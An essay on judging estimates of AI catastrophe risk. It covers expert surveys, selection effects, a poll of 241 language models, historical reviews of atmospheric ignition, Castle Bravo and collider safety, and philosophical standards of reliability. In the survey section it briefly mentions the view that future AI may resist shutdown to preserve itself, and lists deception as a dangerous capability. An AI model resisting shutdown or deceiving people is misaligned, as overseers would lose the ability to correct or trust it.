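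Outside checks are weak for both AI safety researchers and their sceptics. Many safety researchers publish on web forums or release papers before anyone has reviewed them. David Krueger, an AI professor, reported that some avoid established venues because they already work with everyone they want to talk to. But AI researchers in general now rely on unreviewed papers, so sceptical work often goes unreviewed too. Companies review their employees' papers, though not always for accuracy. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look.

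### Two outlooks among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, and at most ten (9%) were AI safety researchers. Field found that certain opinions tended to go together and described two outlooks. People with one outlook see AI as a controllable tool and expect to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, while people with the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself.

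The table gives average agreement with four of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

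The two outlooks overlap more than their names suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Field also counted correlations as low as 0.25 as links between opinions, and links that weak would fit a continuous range of views just as well as two separate camps.

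Many respondents didn't know the main ideas behind the warnings. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Answers differed more by familiarity with scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew this idea, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

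Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship that funded the survey, so they may have picked up both the safety concepts and the concern there. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the other respondents about standard machine learning.

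Field ran a more direct test of the effect of reading by randomly giving each person one of four short texts. Three contained warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's opinions. But a five-minute excerpt does little to reduce unfamiliarity, and only 87 people finished this part, about 22 per text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect.

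### A panel of risk specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel judged 24 kinds of AI risk, looking five years ahead. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

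The panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. It fell to 12% assuming cost-effective precautions. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those were for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

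To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Some joined by invitation or through colleagues, and others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues admit that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only risks in their own specialities, where their concern may be especially high. They also say their panel's probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters', because the panel consisted of risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting.

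Participants had seen one another's views twice before giving their final answers, so those answers are not 272 independent opinions. Seeing others' views may have made the answers more accurate, as discussion did in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, but it makes the panel's agreement less impressive.

Unlike most estimates of AI catastrophe, these can be scored fairly soon. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, the expected number that do so by 2030 is at least

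18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

If nobody takes new precautions and no catastrophe happens, that will count against the panel. It will count less if the risks are closely linked, because there could then be a large chance of no catastrophes and a small chance of many. One disaster could also count under several headings. For example, a disaster caused by an AI-designed weapon would involve both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

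### Selection in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection inflates estimates of AI risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in the safety community. They also think people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Because there is little evidence about AI catastrophe that could change anyone's mind, people tend to keep the opinions they arrived with.

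Selection alone could give a community a large majority who agree about the risk, even if its members never influenced one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people study AI and 2,000 of them think the risk is high. If 30% of the worried people and 2% of the others go into safety research, the safety community will have 600 worried members and 160 unworried ones, so 79% of it will think the risk is high. If 10% of the worried people and 30% of the others join AI companies, 92% of the companies' researchers will think the risk is low.

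Some groups give very different estimates of the risk from AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event at Harvard put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 50.5% on average. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% in 2023. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap. The Harvard question was also worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced for two more years.

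The researchers' figure, a median of 5%, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects selection effects in surveys like this. The commenter compares careless use of AI risk surveys to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God, as evidence that most philosophers are theists.

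The survey's lead researcher answers this charge in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People already committed to warning about AI are therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

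That is a good reply to the complaint about who answers the survey, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes an AI researcher. It also doesn't show that 5% is accurate, because people who have barely considered a question may pick a small round number.

Survey organisers can seldom find out what non-respondents think. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey about when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. One sceptic refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The researchers then pressed 28 non-respondents for answers and got three. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected such machines later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to rule it out.

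Other selection effects could make estimates too low. AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. People who fear AI may turn down jobs at AI companies or leave them, and those who stay have a financial reason to believe their work is safe. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Fear of ridicule may also have kept some academics quiet, since Krueger says most academics considered the field "very fringe" until recently.

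Safety researchers are paid to study the dangers of AI, which gives them a financial reason to believe in those dangers. Transformer argues that company leaders advertise the dangers to present themselves as the responsible people to build AI.

The surveys are only a rough test of whether employment affects people's views of the risks. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts reports medians of at least 5% for both its industry and its academic respondents. Neither comparison separates the effect of a job from the opinions people held before they took it, and neither includes follow-up of people who left.

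Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive and set them aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for making policy, but anyone who wants an accurate estimate has to look for errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would increase the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* asks how large that increase would be, and the same questions about selection apply to anyone who estimates it.

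### Agreement among 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 AI language models from 33 developers. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers' had been:

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
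| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

If the models' answers were independent and unbiased estimates of the risk of human extinction, their average would have a standard error of 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from 9.6% to 10.8%. Nobody should believe the risk is known that precisely. The interval describes how models of this kind tend to answer, and their answers could all be wrong in the same way.

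Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably not independent. Developers train their models on much of the same writing, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging all 241 answers would give only about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates. The researchers disagree so widely that many of them must be far from the truth. The models could all share an error, and readers would not be able to tell from their similar answers.

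Newer models agreed even more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. The later models may be more accurate, or developers may have trained them on more of the same material. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Either better judgement or shared sources could explain this pattern, as well as the greater concern among Field's better-read respondents.

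Kauk suggests testing whether the models would give the same answers if their developers trained them without published estimates. People who have spent years in one community can't unlearn its figures, so it is harder to find out how much of their agreement comes from copying.

### Dissent and public correction

Both sides are somewhat open to criticism. Ahmed's study appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers use, where the people it describes could discuss it. Narayanan and Kapoor thank Ezra Karger, an organiser of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for comments on a draft of their essay. But people who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first win the trust of existing members, even if they work on the subject professionally. These examples don't show how often criticism changes anyone's mind.

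One documented case did lead to a public correction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts, about several scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Each expert estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest to what had happened. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, and the Institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. The two can be very different, because if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all expect most of the panel to choose a different scenario.

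A critic who writes as titotal objected, and, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute changed the wording in its report and forum post. This shows that an outsider without institutional standing can get an error corrected. But the Institute corrected only its description of a survey result, and the experts' forecasts stayed the same. It would be more impressive if a community gave up an argument that many of its members had relied on.

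A possible example is Google DeepMind's decision to pull back from some of its research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. A prominent safety researcher had already called the field's enthusiasm for this work misguided. But Transformer doesn't report why the company did this, and the reasons could have been commercial.

Opinion surveys are another, rougher sign of whether researchers respond to evidence. AI Impacts found the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome in 2016 and in 2023, although AI had improved enormously by then. The respondents may have ignored what they learned, or reassuring and alarming evidence may have roughly cancelled out. The organisers also surveyed different people each time, so the medians can't show how many people changed their minds.

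A fair comparison of warners and sceptics would start by listing specific claims each side made several years ago, such as predictions of what AI systems would be unable to do or of accidents they would cause. Someone could then count how many of the claims failed, and in how many of those cases the person who made the claim publicly withdrew it. Counting withdrawals alone would favour whichever side had made more mistakes.

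## How earlier unprecedented risks were judged

Scientists have had to judge unprecedented dangers before, and some left detailed records of their reasoning. We can easily judge them unfairly because we know how their cases turned out. A fair judgment depends on what someone could have known beforehand, as in the example of the two worlds that differed only in an engineer's illness.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

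Physicists planning the first atomic bomb in the early 1940s wondered whether its heat could fuse atomic nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy fast enough to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Edward Teller credited his colleague Emil Konopinski with proving that it could not spread "under any circumstances".

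Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy by radiation. They most feared the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate they thought was too high. Their policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever their knowledge was uncertain.

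Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. This was a thin margin given the stakes. However, Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could produce such temperatures. They argued that even then, the electrons in so much hot air would lose more energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

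They were much more guarded than the phrase "under any circumstances" suggests. They also acknowledged that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled, and they thought the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work highly desirable.

The 1946 report came after the first test in July 1945, and it is unclear how closely the wartime calculations resembled it. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. A judge with access to the wartime work could still have checked whether the main argument used well-tested physics and whether its guesses were cautious. She would also have noticed that secrecy kept physicists outside the project from looking for mistakes.

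In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The figure is often cited, but Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in the 1946 report that could have produced it. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton seems to have taken the danger seriously, although that doesn't support his number. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

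As with forecasts of extinction, survival is very weak evidence of good reasoning. An uneventful test was only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk was three in a million as it was if the risk was 10%. Later calculations are better evidence. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, working at another American weapons laboratory, concluded that no nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

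### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but it reached 15. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, gives the prediction as 5 to 6. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

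The designers had misjudged the fuel, which was about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. They expected neutrons to turn the lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically, and the lithium-7 to do nothing. But neutrons also turned the lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains. Carson Mark, who led theoretical design at Los Alamos, had speculated that the explosion might be up to 20% larger than predicted, according to the hobbyist website Sonicbomb. Even that would have been about 8 megatons at most.

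The designers were highly capable and worked at the laboratory that had produced the ignition report, so a judge who looked only at their ability would have had no warning. She would have done better to ask what would happen if the lithium-7 were not inert. On the very crude assumption that yield is proportional to active lithium, a prediction of 6 megatons from 40% of the lithium becomes 6/0.4, or 15 megatons, if all of it is active. This exactly matches the actual yield only by coincidence, because much else affects the yield, but with a rough calculation like this the organisers would have known to prepare for a far larger explosion.

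The designers made many assumptions, and a judge in 1954 couldn't have known which one would fail. But she could have asked which assumptions would matter most if they were false, and how well anyone had tested them. The assumption about lithium-7 was among the most important because lithium-7 made up most of the fuel. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had handled their ignorance about nitrogen better, by assuming the worst.

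### The collider safety reviews

In 1999 newspapers and magazines asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might destroy the Earth by smashing gold nuclei together at very high speeds. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) suggests that the physicist Frank Wilczek accidentally started the main controversy while trying to calm fears about black holes. He discussed strangelets, hypothetical specks of strange matter, which contains strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole planet had become strange matter, though Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible".

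Wilczek then reviewed the danger with Jaffe, Busza and a third physicist. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied mainly on theory. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, collisions would have to produce such lumps, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers gave separate reasons for thinking each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

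The argument from the Moon needs extra assumptions because a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would produce a fast-moving strangelet, which might break up before it did any harm, whereas a collider might produce a slow one. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in space. Dangerous strangelets from these collisions would end up in stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how many there can be. This gave an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of a sudden catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years.

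That bound has loopholes too. Kent (2000) notes several in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, though none affects the theoretical arguments. For example, strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. In that case, nearly all strangelets made in space would decay before they reached a star, but one made in a collider could still destroy the Earth.

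In his later paper, Kent concentrates on how the physicists interpreted their bounds. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses that they had noticed how impossible the Moon's survival would be if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, and forgot to check smaller risks. On their most cautious assumptions, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

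| Chance of catastrophe at RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon would have survived |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

On these assumptions, the Moon's survival is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000, but not against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

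The analysis based on exploding stars made a similar mistake when it concluded from its bound that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. The bound was a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe per ten years of operation. Multiplying that by the 50 million ten-year periods in 500 million years gives 1, so the bound allows a catastrophe to be likely during that time. Kent also multiplies the bound for the planned ten years by the world's population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. He argues that no government would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk at the bound would be at least as bad.

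A bound is not an estimate, as Kent stresses, and the true risk may have been zero. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) also emphasises that flaws in the safety analyses don't imply a high risk. Jaffe and colleagues could still be right that theory alone rules out a disaster. But anyone who read the papers and did the multiplication in 1999 could have found the slips without waiting to see what happened when the collider ran.

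Jaffe and colleagues responded conscientiously when Kent criticised their review. They removed the reassuring remarks and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised version, and its website still directed readers to the original in April 2003. The correction did little for members of the public who had only heard the first version.

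### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a method for assessing reports like these. A report that calculates a probability gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Its readers want the chance of catastrophe, whether or not the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

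P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. For her, the probability is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

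The method resembles reliabilism, but it assesses the reliability of kinds of argument instead of people. A reader can ask how often apparently sound scientific arguments turn out to be flawed, even though she can't look up how often physicists have been right about the end of the world. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of flawed papers would be higher if it included errors that don't lead to retraction. Flawed arguments may be less common in physics than in medicine, so the reader still has to decide which class of arguments to base her estimate on, much as she had to decide how to classify Ben's reasoning.

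Looking separately for errors of theory, modelling and calculation can make reasoning about a risk easier to judge. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because the theory of his day did not include radioactive heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues class Castle Bravo as a failure of modelling, since the designers understood the general physics but left out an important reaction. They make a minor error in describing that reaction as the decay of lithium-7, which is stable until a neutron hits it.

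The strangelet analysis based on exploding stars needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk of 2 in 100 million that the argument was meant to establish. In 2005, after the RHIC collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. Observers always find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

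### Whether the other two numbers are only guesses

The obvious objection is that the reader has replaced one calculated number with two invented ones. The table keeps the report's figure of one in a billion and changes her guesses:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
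| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

The objection holds for the figure of one in a million, since other reasonable-looking guesses give very different answers. But the formula also applies to the report's figure of one in a billion. If about one such argument in a thousand is flawed, anyone who accepts that figure must believe that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is well below one in a million, and they need some reason to believe this.

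Some risk estimates are so small that, on any plausible guess, the risk from a possible flaw in the argument behind them is larger than the estimate itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said at a conference that the chance of black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, causing a disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw in his argument were only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would alone contribute a risk of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times his figure.

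The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is the harder of the two numbers to estimate. It is roughly the probability a reader would give to catastrophe if she had never seen the argument, so people with different priors will disagree about it. A flawed proof that dropping a pencil can't destroy the world would worry nobody, because nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could do that. Ord and colleagues add that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world.

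They were less relaxed about the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and only one safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that dangerous black holes were very unlikely before anyone wrote a safety report, and that a mistake in the report wouldn't make them more likely. That may well be right, but it is a further argument that could also be wrong.

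Further arguments do help, because a catastrophe can then happen only if they all fail. Steven Giddings and Mangano argued that tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, those made by cosmic rays would stay electrically charged and get trapped in the Earth, where they would already have done any harm they could. If that was also wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that they share a mistaken assumption, the chance that they all fail is at least that high. Kent made a similar point about RHIC, where the arguments from observation relied partly on the same theory as the others.

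Another objection, that a flaw could just as easily mean the report's figure is too high, is true in general but matters little here because there is hardly any room below one in a billion. The same reasoning lowers a figure that is almost 100%, so the formula applies to claims of certain doom as much as to claims of perfect safety. Ord and colleagues also apply it to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, a reader should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million.

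*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses the complaint about guesswork in the case of AI by comparing people who warn about AI with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Neither group had large trials to draw on, and decision-makers often have to use rough expert probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison supports using rough numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers for AI are as good as those of the engineers, who had at least seen earlier shuttles fly.

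The formula changes estimates like Ana's and Ben's less than it changes an estimate of one in a billion. Suppose each figure is only the result of an argument, each argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and a reader would put the risk at 5% without that argument. Ana's 0.5% then becomes 1.4%, and Ben's 15% becomes 13%. If either of them has already allowed for being wrong, that figure needs no adjustment.

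## Which standard applies when no track record is possible

The physicists who reviewed the dangers of bombs and colliders left calculations that other people could check. Ana and Ben offer mainly their own judgment, and no one can score it. It is tempting to stop asking how reliable they are and to ask only how well they inquired. The reasoning might go like this:

1. People should use a standard only where they can tell whether someone meets it.
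2. No one can tell whether anyone is reliable about unprecedented risks.
3. So people should judge those who estimate such risks by their conduct instead.

This argument is a reconstruction, not any one philosopher's. Even if both premises are true, they show only that critics should stop judging Ana and Ben by their reliability. The conclusion also requires that critics can tell whether someone inquired responsibly, and that no other standard would serve them better. Critics might do better to trust no one, or to assess the reasons people give without judging the people themselves.

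### Whether people have to be able to tell

The first premise is most plausible when a standard serves as advice. "Use reliable methods" doesn't help someone who has no idea which methods are reliable, just as "buy shares that will rise" doesn't help an investor. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, Goldman describes a "regulative" conception, on which a belief is justified if the rules of good procedure prescribe it, and contrasts it with another that he considers equally tenable. A philosopher who wants only to explain what makes beliefs justified can accept a standard that is hard to apply.

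Philosophers disagree about whether advice to a believer can depend on facts she can't access. Many have inferred that if a belief is justified when the believer has done her intellectual duty, and duties have to guide people, then whatever justifies the belief must be accessible to her. Goldman (1999), in *Internalism Exposed*, argues that this doesn't follow, while *Access Internalism and the Guidance Deontological Conception of Justification* defends the inference against him. The dispute is about what can guide Ben, so his critics needn't settle it, because they are outsiders deciding what to make of his estimate.

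Outsiders often care about things they can't observe. A bridge inspector who can't see inside a cable still wants to know whether it is sound. The paint is easier to see, but she would use it only as evidence about the cable, and only if owners who neglect their paint also tend to neglect their cables.

### Whether anyone can tell

The argument also depends on what "tell" means. If it means finding out for certain, the argument would rule out both standards. No one can find out for certain whether a weather forecaster is reliable, because her track record is only evidence, or whether Ben inquired responsibly, because no one can see his motives.

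If "tell" means "have some evidence", the second premise is false. Critics can test Ben's grasp of technical papers, check whether his probabilities are consistent and score his forecasts of AI milestones.

Such evidence is more useful for identifying bad judges than good ones. Suppose 90% of reliable judges and 60% of unreliable ones would pass a test, and a reader starts out 50% confident that Ben is reliable. Her confidence should rise to 60% if he passes and fall to 20% if he fails. She could therefore find good reason to think he isn't a good judge of AI catastrophe, even if she can never show that he is.

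### Conduct as evidence and as a reason for blame

A reliabilist could reply that conduct matters only as evidence of reliability, so it isn't a rival standard. Battaly (2010), in *Attacking Character*, comes close to this view when she discusses whether a speaker's character is relevant to what she says. In one of her examples, Dr. S concludes that a patient has a bacterial infection, ignoring the negative tests, the absence of a fever and her team's disagreement. Battaly argues that others shouldn't believe the diagnosis "solely on her say-so", because doctors who ignore such evidence are unlikely to be right. But they shouldn't conclude that it is false either, since she may be right by chance.

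On this account, motives matter only if they affect what someone does. Battaly says that James Watson and Francis Crick wanted fame and a Nobel Prize but still came to know the structure of DNA. She also says that careful inquiry wouldn't be virtuous in a world where a demon made it unreliable. If conduct matters only because it leads to accuracy, critics can't use it to replace reliability when there is no track record, because they would be relying on a link between care and accuracy that researchers have found only on questions with known answers, where it is modest.

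The counter-reply is that blame and credit depend on conduct alone. Suppose a colour-blind witness says that a red car left the scene of a crime. Battaly thinks we shouldn't just take his word for it, but no one would blame him for his eyesight. Eyesight isn't among the responsibilist virtues, which Battaly (2018) describes in *Intellectual virtue* as traits that people partly control and are partly responsible for. People can also deserve blame when things turn out well. If two inspectors approve identical AI systems without examining them and only one system fails, the inspectors were equally negligent.

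This seems right about blame, though what counts as negligence depends partly on which methods work. We blame an inspector for skipping a check that she should have known tends to find faults, but we don't blame her for failing to consult an astrologer. Credit is more complicated, because Ben can deserve praise for his diligence whatever happens but can get credit for being right only if he is right.

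The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished between conduct that is attributable to someone, because it expresses who she is, and conduct for which she is accountable to others. Brogaard argues that knowledge requires responsibility in the first sense. Ana's decision to stop reading after one afternoon is attributable to her in any case. She becomes accountable for it when others are entitled to expect more of her, as they would be if she were advising a minister.

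People should judge blame by conduct whether or not track records are available. The lack of a record is no reason to change standards when they are deciding whom to trust.

### Five positions

Critics of Ana and Ben could still take any of several positions, most of which have to be pieced together from work on other subjects.

| Position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Keep reliability and use indirect evidence | Reconstructed from reliabilists such as Goldman and from the practice of forecasting researchers |
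| Judge by responsibility | Montmarquet, for blame; the extension to trust is a reconstruction |
| Use both, each for its own question | Reconstructed from Battaly, who combines the two in another way |
| Withhold trust from all estimates | Reconstructed from Sosa's account of suspending judgment |
| Require reasons that the public can examine | Narayanan and Kapoor, for government policy |

Reliability is what matters for trust, but a critic who still judges by it will often have to admit that she doesn't know how reliable someone is. Ana's political record bears on only part of the question, and Ben's care is weak evidence of accuracy. Judging by responsibility gives clearer verdicts, but they can be a poor guide to whom to believe. William Miller published his reasoning and looked for objections to it, and anyone who trusted him for that reason would have expected the Second Advent in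 about 1843.

Battaly thinks that reliabilism and responsibilism are compatible and that each is partly correct. People acquire what she calls low-grade knowledge passively, as when someone sees a page in front of her, and they need only reliable faculties to do so. High-grade knowledge takes deliberate inquiry. In her example, a detective investigates the murder of an accountant, which no one saw. To know that the company's chief executive did it, the detective has to look for evidence and consider other suspects, as an intellectually virtuous person would. The detective also needs good eyesight and reliable reasoning, so high-grade knowledge requires both reliability and responsibility.

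Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is closer to the detective's work, so on Battaly's view Ben would need to reason reliably and do what a virtuous inquirer would do. We could use reliability to decide whom to trust and conduct to decide whom to blame. This goes beyond what she says, but it fits her examples. The colour-blind witness is unreliable but blameless, and a critic who used only one standard would have to overlook one of these facts.

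People can also learn from someone whose word they don't trust. Battaly borrows Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who has knowledge to pass on, and a mere source of information. If the witness always mistakes green for red and says the car was red, a detective who knows about the mistake can work out that it was green. A reader could likewise correct Ben's 15% if she knew that he always exaggerated threefold, but she would need his track record to know that. Without one, she can still use his notes as evidence.

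Someone who trusts none of the estimates can appeal to Sosa's view that declining to judge can show competence. But she has to reject both figures, and her refusal, like Clara's, should not be treated as a low estimate.

### Saying more than a single number

A forecaster who distrusts single probabilities can still report what she knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends two other measures. *P(doom)* is a common name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn compares judging such a risk to rolling a die after seeing only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank.

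Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. She knows of only one star among six sides, so her evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief in a technical sense. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from her ignorance of the other three sides. If she had to give a single probability, she might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides she has seen.

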